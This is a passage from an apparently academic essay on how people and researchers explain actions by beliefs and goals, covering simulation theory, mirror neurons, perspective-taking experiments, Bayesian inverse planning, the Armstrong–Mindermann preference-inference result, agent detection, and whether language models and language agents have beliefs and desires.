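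Some errors look like those of someone who uses herself as a model for other people. Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed thought 60 per cent of other students would agree too, while those who refused thought only 27 per cent would. Short and Riggs point out that simulation explains this more simply than a theory does, because simulators start from their own beliefs and decisions. Saxe herself accepts that simulation can explain why people often assume that others share their knowledge.

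The married couples are harder for simulation theory to explain. Short and Riggs think that a mismatch of feelings and biases can make us too cynical as well as too trusting. But a wife who asked herself how she would divide the blame would have found no self-serving bias to attribute to her husband. She seems to have relied on a general belief that people flatter themselves. So the errors are evidence against the view that people only simulate, but they are consistent with the compromise that Saxe also describes, in which people use general beliefs about minds to set up a simulation and correct its result.

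Defenders of simulation can explain almost any error after the fact by supposing that the wrong things went into the simulation, and defenders of theory can do so by supposing a false rule. Stich and Nichols, who first used errors as an argument against simulation, later suggested that our accurate predictions come from simulation and our inaccurate ones from theory. Saxe replies that this can't be right, because a theory with useful shortcuts will usually give correct answers too.

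Researchers could test which is right by changing the state of the people who make the predictions. They could ask some students to predict Milgram's results while a stern man in a white coat orders them about, and ask others to predict the results without that pressure. If students under pressure predict more obedience, although they have learned nothing new about how people behave, they are probably using their own minds as a model. If their predictions change only when someone tells them a fact about obedience, they are probably using a theory.

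### Mirror neurons

In the 1990s, researchers in Parma, Italy, discovered nerve cells in the brains of macaque monkeys that many people took to be the physical basis of simulation. These mirror neurons fire when a monkey grasps or tears something, and also when it sees another monkey or a person do the same. Some also respond to the sound of an action in the dark. *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System* (2005) recalls the early proposal that such cells let us understand other people's intentions, but grants that a simpler explanation that doesn't involve intentions could account for their basic properties.

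Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" an action means. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, finds that researchers have used "action understanding" to mean at least three things. When a woman picks up a cup, an observer may perceive how her hand moves, identify the cup as the goal of the movement, or work out that she means to clear the table. Only the third identifies her motive in Weber's sense.

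Mirror neurons seem to respond to more than movement. Umiltà and colleagues (2001) showed a monkey a hand reaching behind a screen that hid the end of the action. The cells responded differently to a hand reaching for an object and a hand only miming the reach. Saxe suggested a stricter test. A man sees an apple on a table, and then a screen blocks his view. While the monkey watches, someone takes the apple away, and the man then reaches for the place where it was. The mirror neurons would fire if they respond to what the man believes is there, but not if they respond only to what is really there.

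Many mental states also give an observer's brain nothing to mirror. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, describes a man who stops at the gym early on a Monday, finds it closed, and remembers that it is a national holiday. To explain why he went, we have to say he had forgotten the holiday. Nobody could see him forget, and forgetting did not feel like anything to him.

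The monkey results are also hard to apply to people. Steinhorst and Funke (2014), in *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding*, note that it would be unethical to open healthy people's skulls to record from single cells, so most of the evidence about humans is indirect. Seeing someone in pain does activate some of the same brain areas as being in pain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this response also depends on how close observers feel to the sufferer and whether they think the pain is deserved, so it seems to reflect what they already think about the situation.

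Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, tested the human mirror system more directly. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area at the front left of the brain while people watched hand actions and had to identify either the action or the intention behind it. They concluded that the area helps people identify actions but not intentions.

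This agrees with the more modest view that mirror neurons play some part in recognising what others are doing. According to *Learning to understand others' actions* (2010), they may do so even if monkeys and people acquire them just by repeatedly seeing an action while performing it. *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, a survey of research since 1996, reports that criticism, notably by the neuroscientist Gregory Hickok, has made researchers more cautious. None of this refutes Stueber, whose claim is about thinking through someone's reasons. If the neighbour re-enacts the woman's reasoning about the well, he presumably uses whatever parts of his brain he uses for his own reasoning.

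### How accurate people are

William Ickes, an American psychologist, developed the best-known way to measure how well people know what others are thinking. A hidden camera films two people in a waiting room. Afterwards each watches the film alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Each then watches the film again, and the experimenter stops it wherever the other person had stopped it, so that the viewer can guess what the other wrote. Independent judges give each guess 0 points if it has nothing to do with what the other wrote, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. Each person's score is the percentage of possible points they earned.

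Strangers score about 20 per cent on average in such studies, and close friends and spouses only about 30 to 35 per cent. Stinson and Ickes (1992) compared male friends with male strangers and traced the friends' advantage to what they already knew about each other's lives. The test is hard, since even a man's wife may not guess that he was wondering at a given moment whether he had locked the car. Explaining why a woman walks to the river is much easier. If friends do better because they know more, that leaves open whether imagining another's perspective adds anything to that knowledge.

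### Imagining and asking

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments to test whether imagining oneself in another person's place helps people read that person's mind more accurately. They first described some of the experiments to 336 people, about two thirds of whom expected that it would. In each experiment, they told some participants to put themselves in the other person's place and gave a control group no such instruction.

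In the first fifteen experiments, strangers had to recognise emotions from faces, eyes or postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, or detect lies. Those who followed the instruction to imagine the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so and took longer over the task, but they were slightly less accurate. In the next nine, people predicted what a spouse, a friend or a new acquaintance would say about things like films, jokes, bowling or police violence, or what a colleague thought of them. Again the instruction did not help. Over all 25 experiments, the people who imagined the other's perspective scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the control groups, which is a small difference. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 59 per cent of the control group did better than the average person in the other group.

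The instruction did reduce one error. In four experiments, participants read about a girl called Vicki who puts her violin in a blue box and goes out, after which her sister moves it to a red one. They then estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each box first. People who put themselves in Vicki's place gave the red box a lower probability, so they relied less on what they knew and she didn't. But relying less on one's own view helps only when the other person's view is different. The researchers mention an earlier study of married couples (Hoch, 1987), in which people would have predicted their partner's opinions more accurately if they had given their own.

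The last experiment compared imagining with asking. One partner in each of 104 couples, together for ten years on average, predicted on a seven-point scale how much the other would agree with each of 20 statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others first spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

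| Preparation | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 6.4 and 7.4 (two groups) | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The difference between 4.9 and 4.0 may be due to chance, but the people who had imagined their partner's day were also further off on average, and that difference was statistically significant. Asking helped, as expected, since these people asked about the very statements they later had to predict. They did not do better on statements they hadn't discussed. More surprisingly, the last column shows that people who had heard the answers were hardly more confident than people who were guessing, and that everyone thought they were right far more often than they were.

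Eyal and colleagues conclude that people who want to know what someone thinks should ask rather than try to imagine it. This advice is good for opinions but less certain for reasons. A husband who can report that he dislikes bowling may still be wrong about why he gave it up. In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem observed that people who explained their own actions often made the same errors as people who had only read about those actions. So even a sincere answer may come partly from a general theory of why people do things.

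The experiments do not rule out simulation. The control groups also had to work out what other people thought, and, as the researchers point out, they may have done it by imagining themselves in those people's place without being told to. The researchers tested whether trying harder to take someone's perspective adds anything, and they found no sign that it does.

Another experiment they describe suggests when one's own mind is a good model. Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) had people guess how someone felt about a series of emotionally powerful pictures. Some watched a video of the person's face, while others saw the pictures themselves. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate, although people tended to expect seeing the face to help much more. If a picture of a snarling dog frightens me, it probably frightens you too. One's own reactions can be a good guide to how someone else feels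 in the same situation, but imagining the situation is much less reliable. Walking around a room in a blindfold resembles being blind, but it teaches a sighted person little about what it is like to have been blind all one's life.

None of the 25 experiments tested Stueber's claim either, because none asked people why someone had made a decision. To test it, researchers could give two groups the same full record of what Anna believed and wanted before she turned down the job. One group would think the decision through as if they were her. The other would use only general information about people in similar situations. If independent evidence showed that the first group was better at identifying the considerations that changed her mind, perspective-taking would be a source of knowledge about reasons. If both groups did equally well, it would be one way among others of using what we already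 know. In either case, historians would still have to check their explanations against the evidence, as Hempel said.

### Triangles that chase each other

Even if people mostly apply a theory to one another, they may think about minds and mechanisms in different ways. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed how readily people start talking about motives. They made a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around and into a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened, and only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others told a story about people, in which the large triangle was typically a bully who fought the small one and chased the disc.

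Not everyone sees the film this way. Ami Klin (2000) showed it to autistic adolescents and adults with normal verbal intelligence, who mentioned only about a quarter of the social events in the story. Some researchers take this as evidence that most people are especially ready to see motives in certain kinds of movement. Another possible explanation is that the film is much easier to describe as a chase than as a list of positions, as Dennett would expect. People also explain the behaviour of self-driving cars by beliefs and goals, so this readiness does not depend on the thing looking human.

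### Brain regions for people and for objects

The brain evidence for two modes of thinking is stronger. Saxe summarises studies that scanned people's brains as they read stories. Several regions, including one on each side where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, became active when a character had a true or false belief. They did not respond to stories about physical causes or about out-of-date photographs, which resemble false beliefs because they show the world as it used to be.

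But the difference in response to these stories does not match the difference between empathetic and reductive explanation, because the same regions did not respond to stories about hunger, tiredness or thirst. The neighbour's empathetic explanation of the woman's walk to the well includes both her thirst and her belief that there is water in it. On Saxe's evidence, he uses these regions when he thinks about her belief but not when he thinks about her thirst.

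Anthony Jack and colleagues (2013) tested whether thinking about people gets in the way of thinking about objects. In a brain scanner, 45 students solved social problems, about what somebody thought or felt, and mechanical problems, about how physical objects would behave, presented as text or short videos. The researchers also recorded brain activity while the students rested, so they could tell whether a task lowered activity in a region or only raised it less than the other task did. Social problems raised activity in one network of regions and lowered it in another, while mechanical problems did the opposite. The researchers concluded that the brain limits our ability to think in both ways at once.

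This could explain why people often feel that a description of brain cells leaves the person out. If attending to mechanisms makes it harder to think about someone's feelings, the feelings will seem to be missing from the description, whether or not anything is. But lower activity in a network does not by itself show that people can't use it. The students also weren't explaining the same person in two ways, and predicting how a lever will move is different from explaining how a woman's salty blood leads her to drink.

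A better test would use the same action throughout. Participants could explain the woman's walk by her beliefs and goals while keeping in mind a second explanation of it, either a physiological one or an equally complicated one that also uses beliefs and goals. If the task were consistently harder with the physiological explanation, and damage to different parts of the brain could destroy either ability while sparing the other, this would be good evidence for two modes. If the physiological explanation made the task no harder once people knew enough physiology, the apparent conflict would be mostly due to unfamiliarity.

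### Liking the explanation and feeling for the person

People also respond differently to these two types of explanation, which can distort their judgement. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) asked people to rate explanations of findings from six fields, ranging from physics to social science. Some explanations included an added detail from a more basic science that made no difference to the logic. An explanation of a psychological finding, for example, might mention the brain area involved, and one of a biological finding might mention molecules. People rated explanations with the irrelevant detail as better. Earlier studies had found this effect for neuroscience in psychology, but here it held across the sciences, so people seem to have a general preference for reductive detail.

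Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) combined the results of 60 experiments and found that irrelevant neuroscience has a real but mild effect on people's judgments. The effect was stronger for text than for pictures of brains, and stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they acted as jurors. Theodore Abel complained that understanding a motive only satisfies our curiosity. An irrelevant mention of the frontal lobes can do that too, so feeling satisfied is weak evidence for an explanation, whether empathetic or reductive.

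Biological explanations of a person's behaviour can also reduce empathy for that person. Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) gave American mental-health clinicians descriptions of patients with conditions such as depression or schizophrenia. Some descriptions explained the symptoms by genes and brain chemistry, and others by events in the patient's life. The clinicians reported less empathy for patients whose symptoms were explained biologically, although one might expect them to be kinder to these patients because nobody is to blame for their genes.

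The researchers measured empathy by asking how compassionate or warm the clinicians felt, which is closer to what earlier sections called sympathy. A clinician may feel less warmth towards a patient and still know what he believes and wants. Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener (2013) combined 28 experiments and found that biological explanations made people blame patients less but feel more pessimistic about recovery. These findings are good reasons for clinicians to be careful how they talk about patients, but they don't show which explanation of a patient's symptoms is correct.

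### Why two modes of thinking would not settle the matter

Even if further experiments proved that people use separate abilities to think about minds and about mechanisms, that would not show that minds and mechanisms need two kinds of correct explanation. We can learn a coin's shape by sight or by touch. Sight and touch depend on different parts of the brain, and people can lose one and keep the other, but the coin has only one shape. Similarly, the neighbour and the physiologist could be using different abilities to learn about one state of the woman's body, as Lewis and Kim believed.

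A way of thinking can also come naturally to us and still give wrong results. Most of Heider and Simmel's students described a bully, but the triangles were pieces of cardboard that somebody moved between frames. People who expect the inner tube to keep curving are wrong, though the same way of thinking serves them well enough with bicycles and falling apples.

Discovering that people use one general ability for everything would not settle the matter either. Dray could still hold explanations of actions to a standard that doesn't apply to explanations of burst pipes. A brain scan of the neighbour might show how he arrived at his explanation of the chopping, but someone would have to examine the woodcutter to find out whether the chopping is for firewood or to win a bet.

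## Whether behaviour can settle what an agent believes and wants

The neighbour can't look inside the woodcutter's head, so he has to work out from what he sees whether the man wants firewood, is letting off steam or is trying to win a bet. Psychologists and computer scientists have an exact rule for calculating how strongly a piece of behaviour supports one motive over another. But there is a proof that behaviour alone, however much of it we observe, cannot tell us what an agent wants.

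### From the action back to the goal

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the rule, which is called Bayes' rule, in one line:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability that someone has a certain goal, given what he has done. It is proportional to the probability that he would act this way if he had the goal, multiplied by the probability we gave to that goal before seeing him act.

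Suppose the neighbour considers only two of the motives on Weber's list, firewood and rage. From what he knows of the man, he gives firewood a probability of 0.8 and rage 0.2. Then he sees the man stack the split logs neatly against the wall. He thinks a man who wants firewood would do this nine times out of ten, and a man in a rage once in ten.

Firewood: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
Rage: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

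The two probabilities have to add up to 1, so he divides each number by their sum, 0.74. Firewood rises to about 0.97 and rage falls to 0.03. A neighbour who had started out thinking the two equally likely would have reached only 0.9 for firewood. *What Are They Up To?*, an experimental study of how people recognise intentions, similarly found that people's prior expectations interact with what they see. The rule compares only the goals somebody has thought of. A man chopping to win a bet may stack his logs too, but the neighbour can't infer the bet if it isn't on his list.

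The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 have to come from somewhere. Researchers usually get them by working out how someone with the goal would plan to reach it. This is why they call the method inverse planning: a planner starts with a goal and produces actions, while the observer starts with the actions and works back to the goal. A common formula is

P(action | goal) ∝ e^(−β × cost)

where the cost is what it takes to reach the goal by way of that action, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses the cheaper way. Suppose the woodcutter can reach the shed in two minutes across the yard or in four minutes round the pond. If β is 1, he will cross the yard about 88 per cent of the time. If β is 0, he is as likely to go one way as the other, and if β is large, he will almost never go round the pond. So if he does go that way, he probably wants something by the pond.

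This formula allows for random slips but, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges, not for other ways of being less than fully rational. If someone is late because he always underestimates how long a job will take, an observer who uses the formula may conclude that he likes being late.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues therefore modelled agents who plan only a little way ahead and then plan again (*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, 2020). Such an agent may walk to a locked door, find that he has no key and turn back. Their program could infer goals correctly even from failed attempts, and did better than earlier methods.

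### How the calculations compare with people's judgements

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people judge goals in roughly this way. Participants watched an animated figure move through a simple maze containing several objects it might be heading for. Their model assumed that the figure usually takes the shortest route, counting a diagonal step as √2 times as long as a straight one. In one experiment, people judged the figure's goal while it was moving. In another, they judged what its goal had been at an earlier point, and in a third, they predicted where it would go next.

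The difficulty was deciding what counts as a goal. Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and finished her errand. The researchers compared models in which goals can change, models that allow a smaller goal on the way to the main one, and a simple rule based only on the direction of movement. They concluded that people's judgements about movement in mazes fit approximately rational inference, and that people can switch between different ideas of what a goal is.

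These models assumed that the figure knew where everything was. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presented a model that jointly infers what someone believes, wants and can see. In one experiment of this kind, a hungry student sees a Korean food truck in the nearer of two car parks but walks on to check the other, which was out of sight. Observers conclude that he would prefer some other food and thinks a truck selling it may be there. Neither the belief nor the desire alone would explain his walk. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse-planning models can closely match how observers infer beliefs, preferences, costs and even habits from behaviour.

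But these results don't show that the observers are right. The figure in the maze is a drawing and wants nothing, so the researchers could only test whether their model agreed with people's judgments. Real settings also allow far more plans than a small maze. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) assumes that people cannot consider all of them, and proposes that they first guess which plan someone is following and then infer the goal from it.

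### Opposite goals behind the same choices

All these models assume that the agent chooses sensibly, apart from a few slips or a short planning horizon. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if the observer must infer how rational the agent is as well as what it wants. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action it could take in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's good sense, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

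Consider an agent that always picks A when it can have A or B. At least three pairs fit:

| What it wants | How it chooses | What it picks |
|---|---|---|
| A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 | It takes whatever has the highest value | A |
| A is worth −1 and B is worth 0 | It takes whatever has the lowest value | A |
| Nothing: A and B are both worth 0 | It follows the rule "take A" | A |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line: a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. More observation would not rule out any reward function, since they assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

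All three pairs predict A, so an observer who only wants to predict the agent doesn't need to choose between them. He does need to choose if he wants to help, because being given A would please the first agent in the table, make the second worse off, and not matter to the third. He also has no safe option, because whatever he does, there is some reward function by which his conduct is at least half as bad as the worst he could have done.

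### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out the explanation that a man hates firewood and always does the worst thing by his own standards, though one would expect it to.

Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair of reward function and planner that fits an agent's behaviour is enough to generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour. Adding the few lines needed to say "the agent wants nothing and just does this" to the shortest description of the behaviour gives a pair that is almost as simple as any pair that fits could be. The same goes for "the agent wants to do exactly what it does, and does it".

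The pair that most people would call correct also has to specify where a person's choices depart from what he wants, and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Separating what these people like from how the digits misled them requires an estimate of the effect for each product, and perhaps for each person. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is therefore more complex than the others. They support this partly by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple method for telling preferences from mistakes.

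They do show that the reversed pair is about as simple as the correct one. Reversing both everything a man wants and how he chooses leaves his behaviour unchanged, and adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. Likewise, changing the sign of both β and the cost in the formula for the woodcutter's route leaves every probability the same.

These results depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they admit that there is no accepted definition of a reasonable one. They also found that counting the time a program takes to run makes little difference for these pairs.

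### Assuming that people make sense

Davidson faced much the same problem in interpreting what people say. When a man calls his stove "empty" and then warms his hands at it, we have to work out from one remark both what he believes and what he means by the word. Davidson assumes that people's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. This roughly fixes what the man believes, so that we can work out what he means.

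The principle of charity rules out the reversed woodcutter, because we could not understand a man as acting on his desires if he hated firewood, believed that chopping would produce it and chopped every Saturday for that reason. David Lewis would reach the same result from the meaning of "want". If wanting firewood is being in a state that leads people to get firewood when they can, then the man wants it, whatever number a table assigns to that desire. This is a good answer to the second row, because "wants" there has lost the connection with action that gives the word its ordinary sense.

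But charity doesn't determine how much irrationality we should allow. If we assume that people are perfectly rational, then a man who loses at chess or misspells "yacht" must have wanted to. Armstrong and Mindermann direct this objection at economists who infer people's preferences from their choices. People can fail to reach a goal they could have reached without wanting to fail. So a charitable interpreter also has to assume that people want the sorts of things people usually want and make the sorts of mistakes people usually make.

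The hard cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a man smokes twenty cigarettes a day and says that he wants to stop. Perhaps he does want to stop but his craving is too strong, or perhaps he prefers smoking and only says what his doctor likes to hear. If he gives his cigarettes to his wife every morning, that supports the first interpretation. But if he begs for them back every evening, we still have to decide whether the morning or the evening shows what he really wants. We could know exactly what he would do at every hour of the day and still disagree. Both interpretations make him reasonably sensible, but they lead to opposite advice for his wife.

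### Assumptions that people share

Still, people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they are partly about what counts as reasonable.

Babies seem to make some assumptions about how agents act. Baker and colleagues (2009) describe experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others in which infants of six to twelve months watched simple shapes move around obstacles. Infants who knew any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal could infer the third. For example, they expected a shape that had gone round a wall to take the direct route once the wall was gone. Liu and Spelke (2016) say that the assumption that agents seek rewards and avoid costs has long been proposed as a basic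 principle of how people understand one another, but they regard its origin as an open question.

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), where he says that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He thinks other people's preferences seem to be facts only because evolution gave us all much the same "empathy machine" for attributing them. On this view, a powerful artificial intelligence could know everything about human behaviour, conclude that people are fully rational, and not be wrong.

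The same mental machinery misleads people about things that are not human. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* gives the example of the gods people once saw in the weather, and *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a blog post that continues the argument, adds the stock market. "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation of thunder than electromagnetism only to someone who already has a human brain that can imagine anger. The post suggests that if humans and aliens met, they would misjudge each other's motives, no matter how much information either side had.

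A reader replied that people can learn what a motive is the way they learn what a doorknob is. He imagines a new factory worker whose colleague sometimes says the big machine is "flooping" and hits it. Nobody defines the word, but after a few weeks the new worker knows that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and has a loose belt. Aliens who saw enough examples labelled "he wants to take a walk" could likewise learn what we mean by "want", although they would be unsure about borderline cases. The response to him was that goals are interpretations and don't exist in the world as doorknobs do.

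That answer is circular. The theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity do not single out one set of preferences, but it leaves open whether something else does. The reader's method has a weakness too, because somebody has to label the examples. People agree about a man who says he fancies a walk and reaches for his coat, so the aliens could learn from such cases to apply the word as we do. But different people would label the smoker differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite one in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

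### Agent or device

The third row of the table raises a different problem, since an agent that follows a rule may not want anything. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used Bayes' rule to decide when to describe something by its goals. They took the idea from Dennett's physical and intentional stances. They call something a device if we describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve.

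They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle responds only to its last move and to what is in front of it, for example by turning whenever it meets a wall. There are 24 combinations of last move and thing in front, and four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, such sets of rules. As an agent, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move. The researchers calculated how probable the observed path is on each description, averaging over all the sets of rules or all the goals. If both descriptions are equally likely to begin with, then

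P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The results for five of the paths were as follows:

| Path | Better description | How many times more probable it makes the path |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | Almost 100,000 |
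| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | Agent | About 700 trillion |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The triangle that wastes 30 steps still counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there. The triangle that turns towards another balloon counts as an agent only if the calculation allows for a change of goal. Otherwise the calculation strongly favours the device description. Neither description fits the random path well, but the calculation compares only those two.

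Orseau and colleagues also apply this comparison informally to a falling stone and to AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. One part of AlphaGo is a neural network that responds to the position on the board without looking ahead. Describing its responses would take an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

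Whether a system is judged to be an agent or a device depends on which device descriptions we allow. If any computer program may count as a device, then so may a program that contains a goal and works out how to reach it. The agent description can then never be much shorter than the best device description, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with relying on simplicity. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, or taking into account what the observer knows and can calculate. They call the resulting probability subjective and did not compare it with human judgements.

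### Changing what an action brings about

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this test considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, so that its position is perfect for stopping the water. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not move to a better place if the pipe were wider.

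Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, with a probability of 0.30. Now suppose that we usually put the cheese on the left instead, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it is after the cheese, it will start going left. It will also start going left if we leave the cheese where it was but make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. A mouse that merely had the habit of going right would do neither.

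Further changes can separate what the mouse wants from what it treats as a means. If we give it the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, it should stop responding to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it should also stop responding to where we put the cheese. By making such changes one at a time, Kenton and colleagues can draw a diagram of which things are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions.

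One of these assumptions is that every agent always does what is best for its goals. Without it, the experiments can't rule out a mouse that hates cheese and always picks the worst option, because that mouse would change direction in all the same cases. The experiments thus show what the mouse's choices depend on, but we can conclude that it likes the cheese only if we assume it chooses what is best for its goals. The goal that the experiments identify also depends on what the researchers include in the diagram. If they leave out the cheese and record only the mouse's position, the position will look like its goal.

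By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. This is close to Weber's view that a clock's purpose lies in the people who made it and use it.

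A change of circumstances is often enough to reveal a person's motive, as when the woodcutter's brother calls off the bet. If we already know what someone wants, such changes can also show what he believes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) sets out a procedure that mixes two altered situations in different proportions until the agent switches from one decision to another. A bookmaker could do something similar with a woman who wants only to make money. He offers her a choice between ten pounds if it rains tomorrow and a guaranteed sum, which he gradually raises. If she switches to the guaranteed sum when it reaches three pounds, she thinks the chance of rain is about 30 per cent. But if she also enjoys gambling, she may think the chance is lower.

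### Whether explanations by parts have the same problem

We can't tell what parts something has from its behaviour any better than we can tell what it wants. Suppose a sealed box has two switches and a lamp, and the lamp lights only when both switches are on. The box might contain a single wire running through both switches, or a computer chip that checks them. Someone who has tried all four combinations knows everything about how the box behaves but still can't tell which it contains. She can open the box and look at its parts, though, which she couldn't do with wants.

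Even then, some descriptions of the parts remain unsettled. Suppose an electronic component called a gate has two inputs and one output, and its output voltage is high when both input voltages are high and low otherwise. If a high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are. If a low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is true whenever at least one input is. As with the reversed preferences, changing all the labels at once doesn't change anything the gate does. But people can disagree about the labels and still agree about the voltages, so a reductive explanation is open to this doubt only when it includes a claim about what a part stands for or what it is for.

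We can look for a difference between the two kinds of explanation by asking people who disagree to name in advance a finding that would settle the matter. Two physiologists who disagree about which nerve carries the signal to the woodcutter's shoulder can agree to numb one and see whether he can still lift the axe. Two neighbours who disagree about the bet can also agree on a test. The difference would show in a dispute like the one about the smoker if people who knew all the facts about his behaviour and his brain still could not agree on what would settle it. If facts about his brain did settle it, as Lewis would expect, then facts could settle what he wants just as they can settle how the box is wired.

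Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how looking inside an agent might help show what it believes and wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, a very strong hand that he can beat only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and both players show their cards. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

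But we would have to know that this number in her head is her estimate of the chance of winning. Researchers could change her cards, or Bob's manner, and see which affects the number. To tell whether it represents the chance of winning or of losing, they would have to see what it affects, such as whether she expects to be richer when it is high. They would then need a way to recognise what she expects.

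## Whether beliefs and goals explain what AI systems do

Researchers can put an AI system in the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence of its instructions and see how its behavior changes. Nobody could test a poker player this way. But researchers still disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and goals, and about whether it helps to talk as if they did.

Most of the disagreement concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text it is responding to, including the user's request, is its context. People who use these models often explain them by beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a programmer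 who decides that Google's model Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using one software tool when he is using another, so he mentions the right tool in his next request.

### A party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some AI systems really have beliefs and desires, according to most philosophical accounts of them. They discuss language agents, programs that combine a language model with written records of what the agent has seen, what it wants and what it plans to do. In 2023, Park and colleagues filled a simulated town called Smallville with such agents. Each agent starts with a description of its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around town, the program records its observations in English sentences. The language model selects the sentences that matter, draws general conclusions from them and makes a plan for the day,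 which it can revise if something happens. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there and worked their suggestions into its plans.

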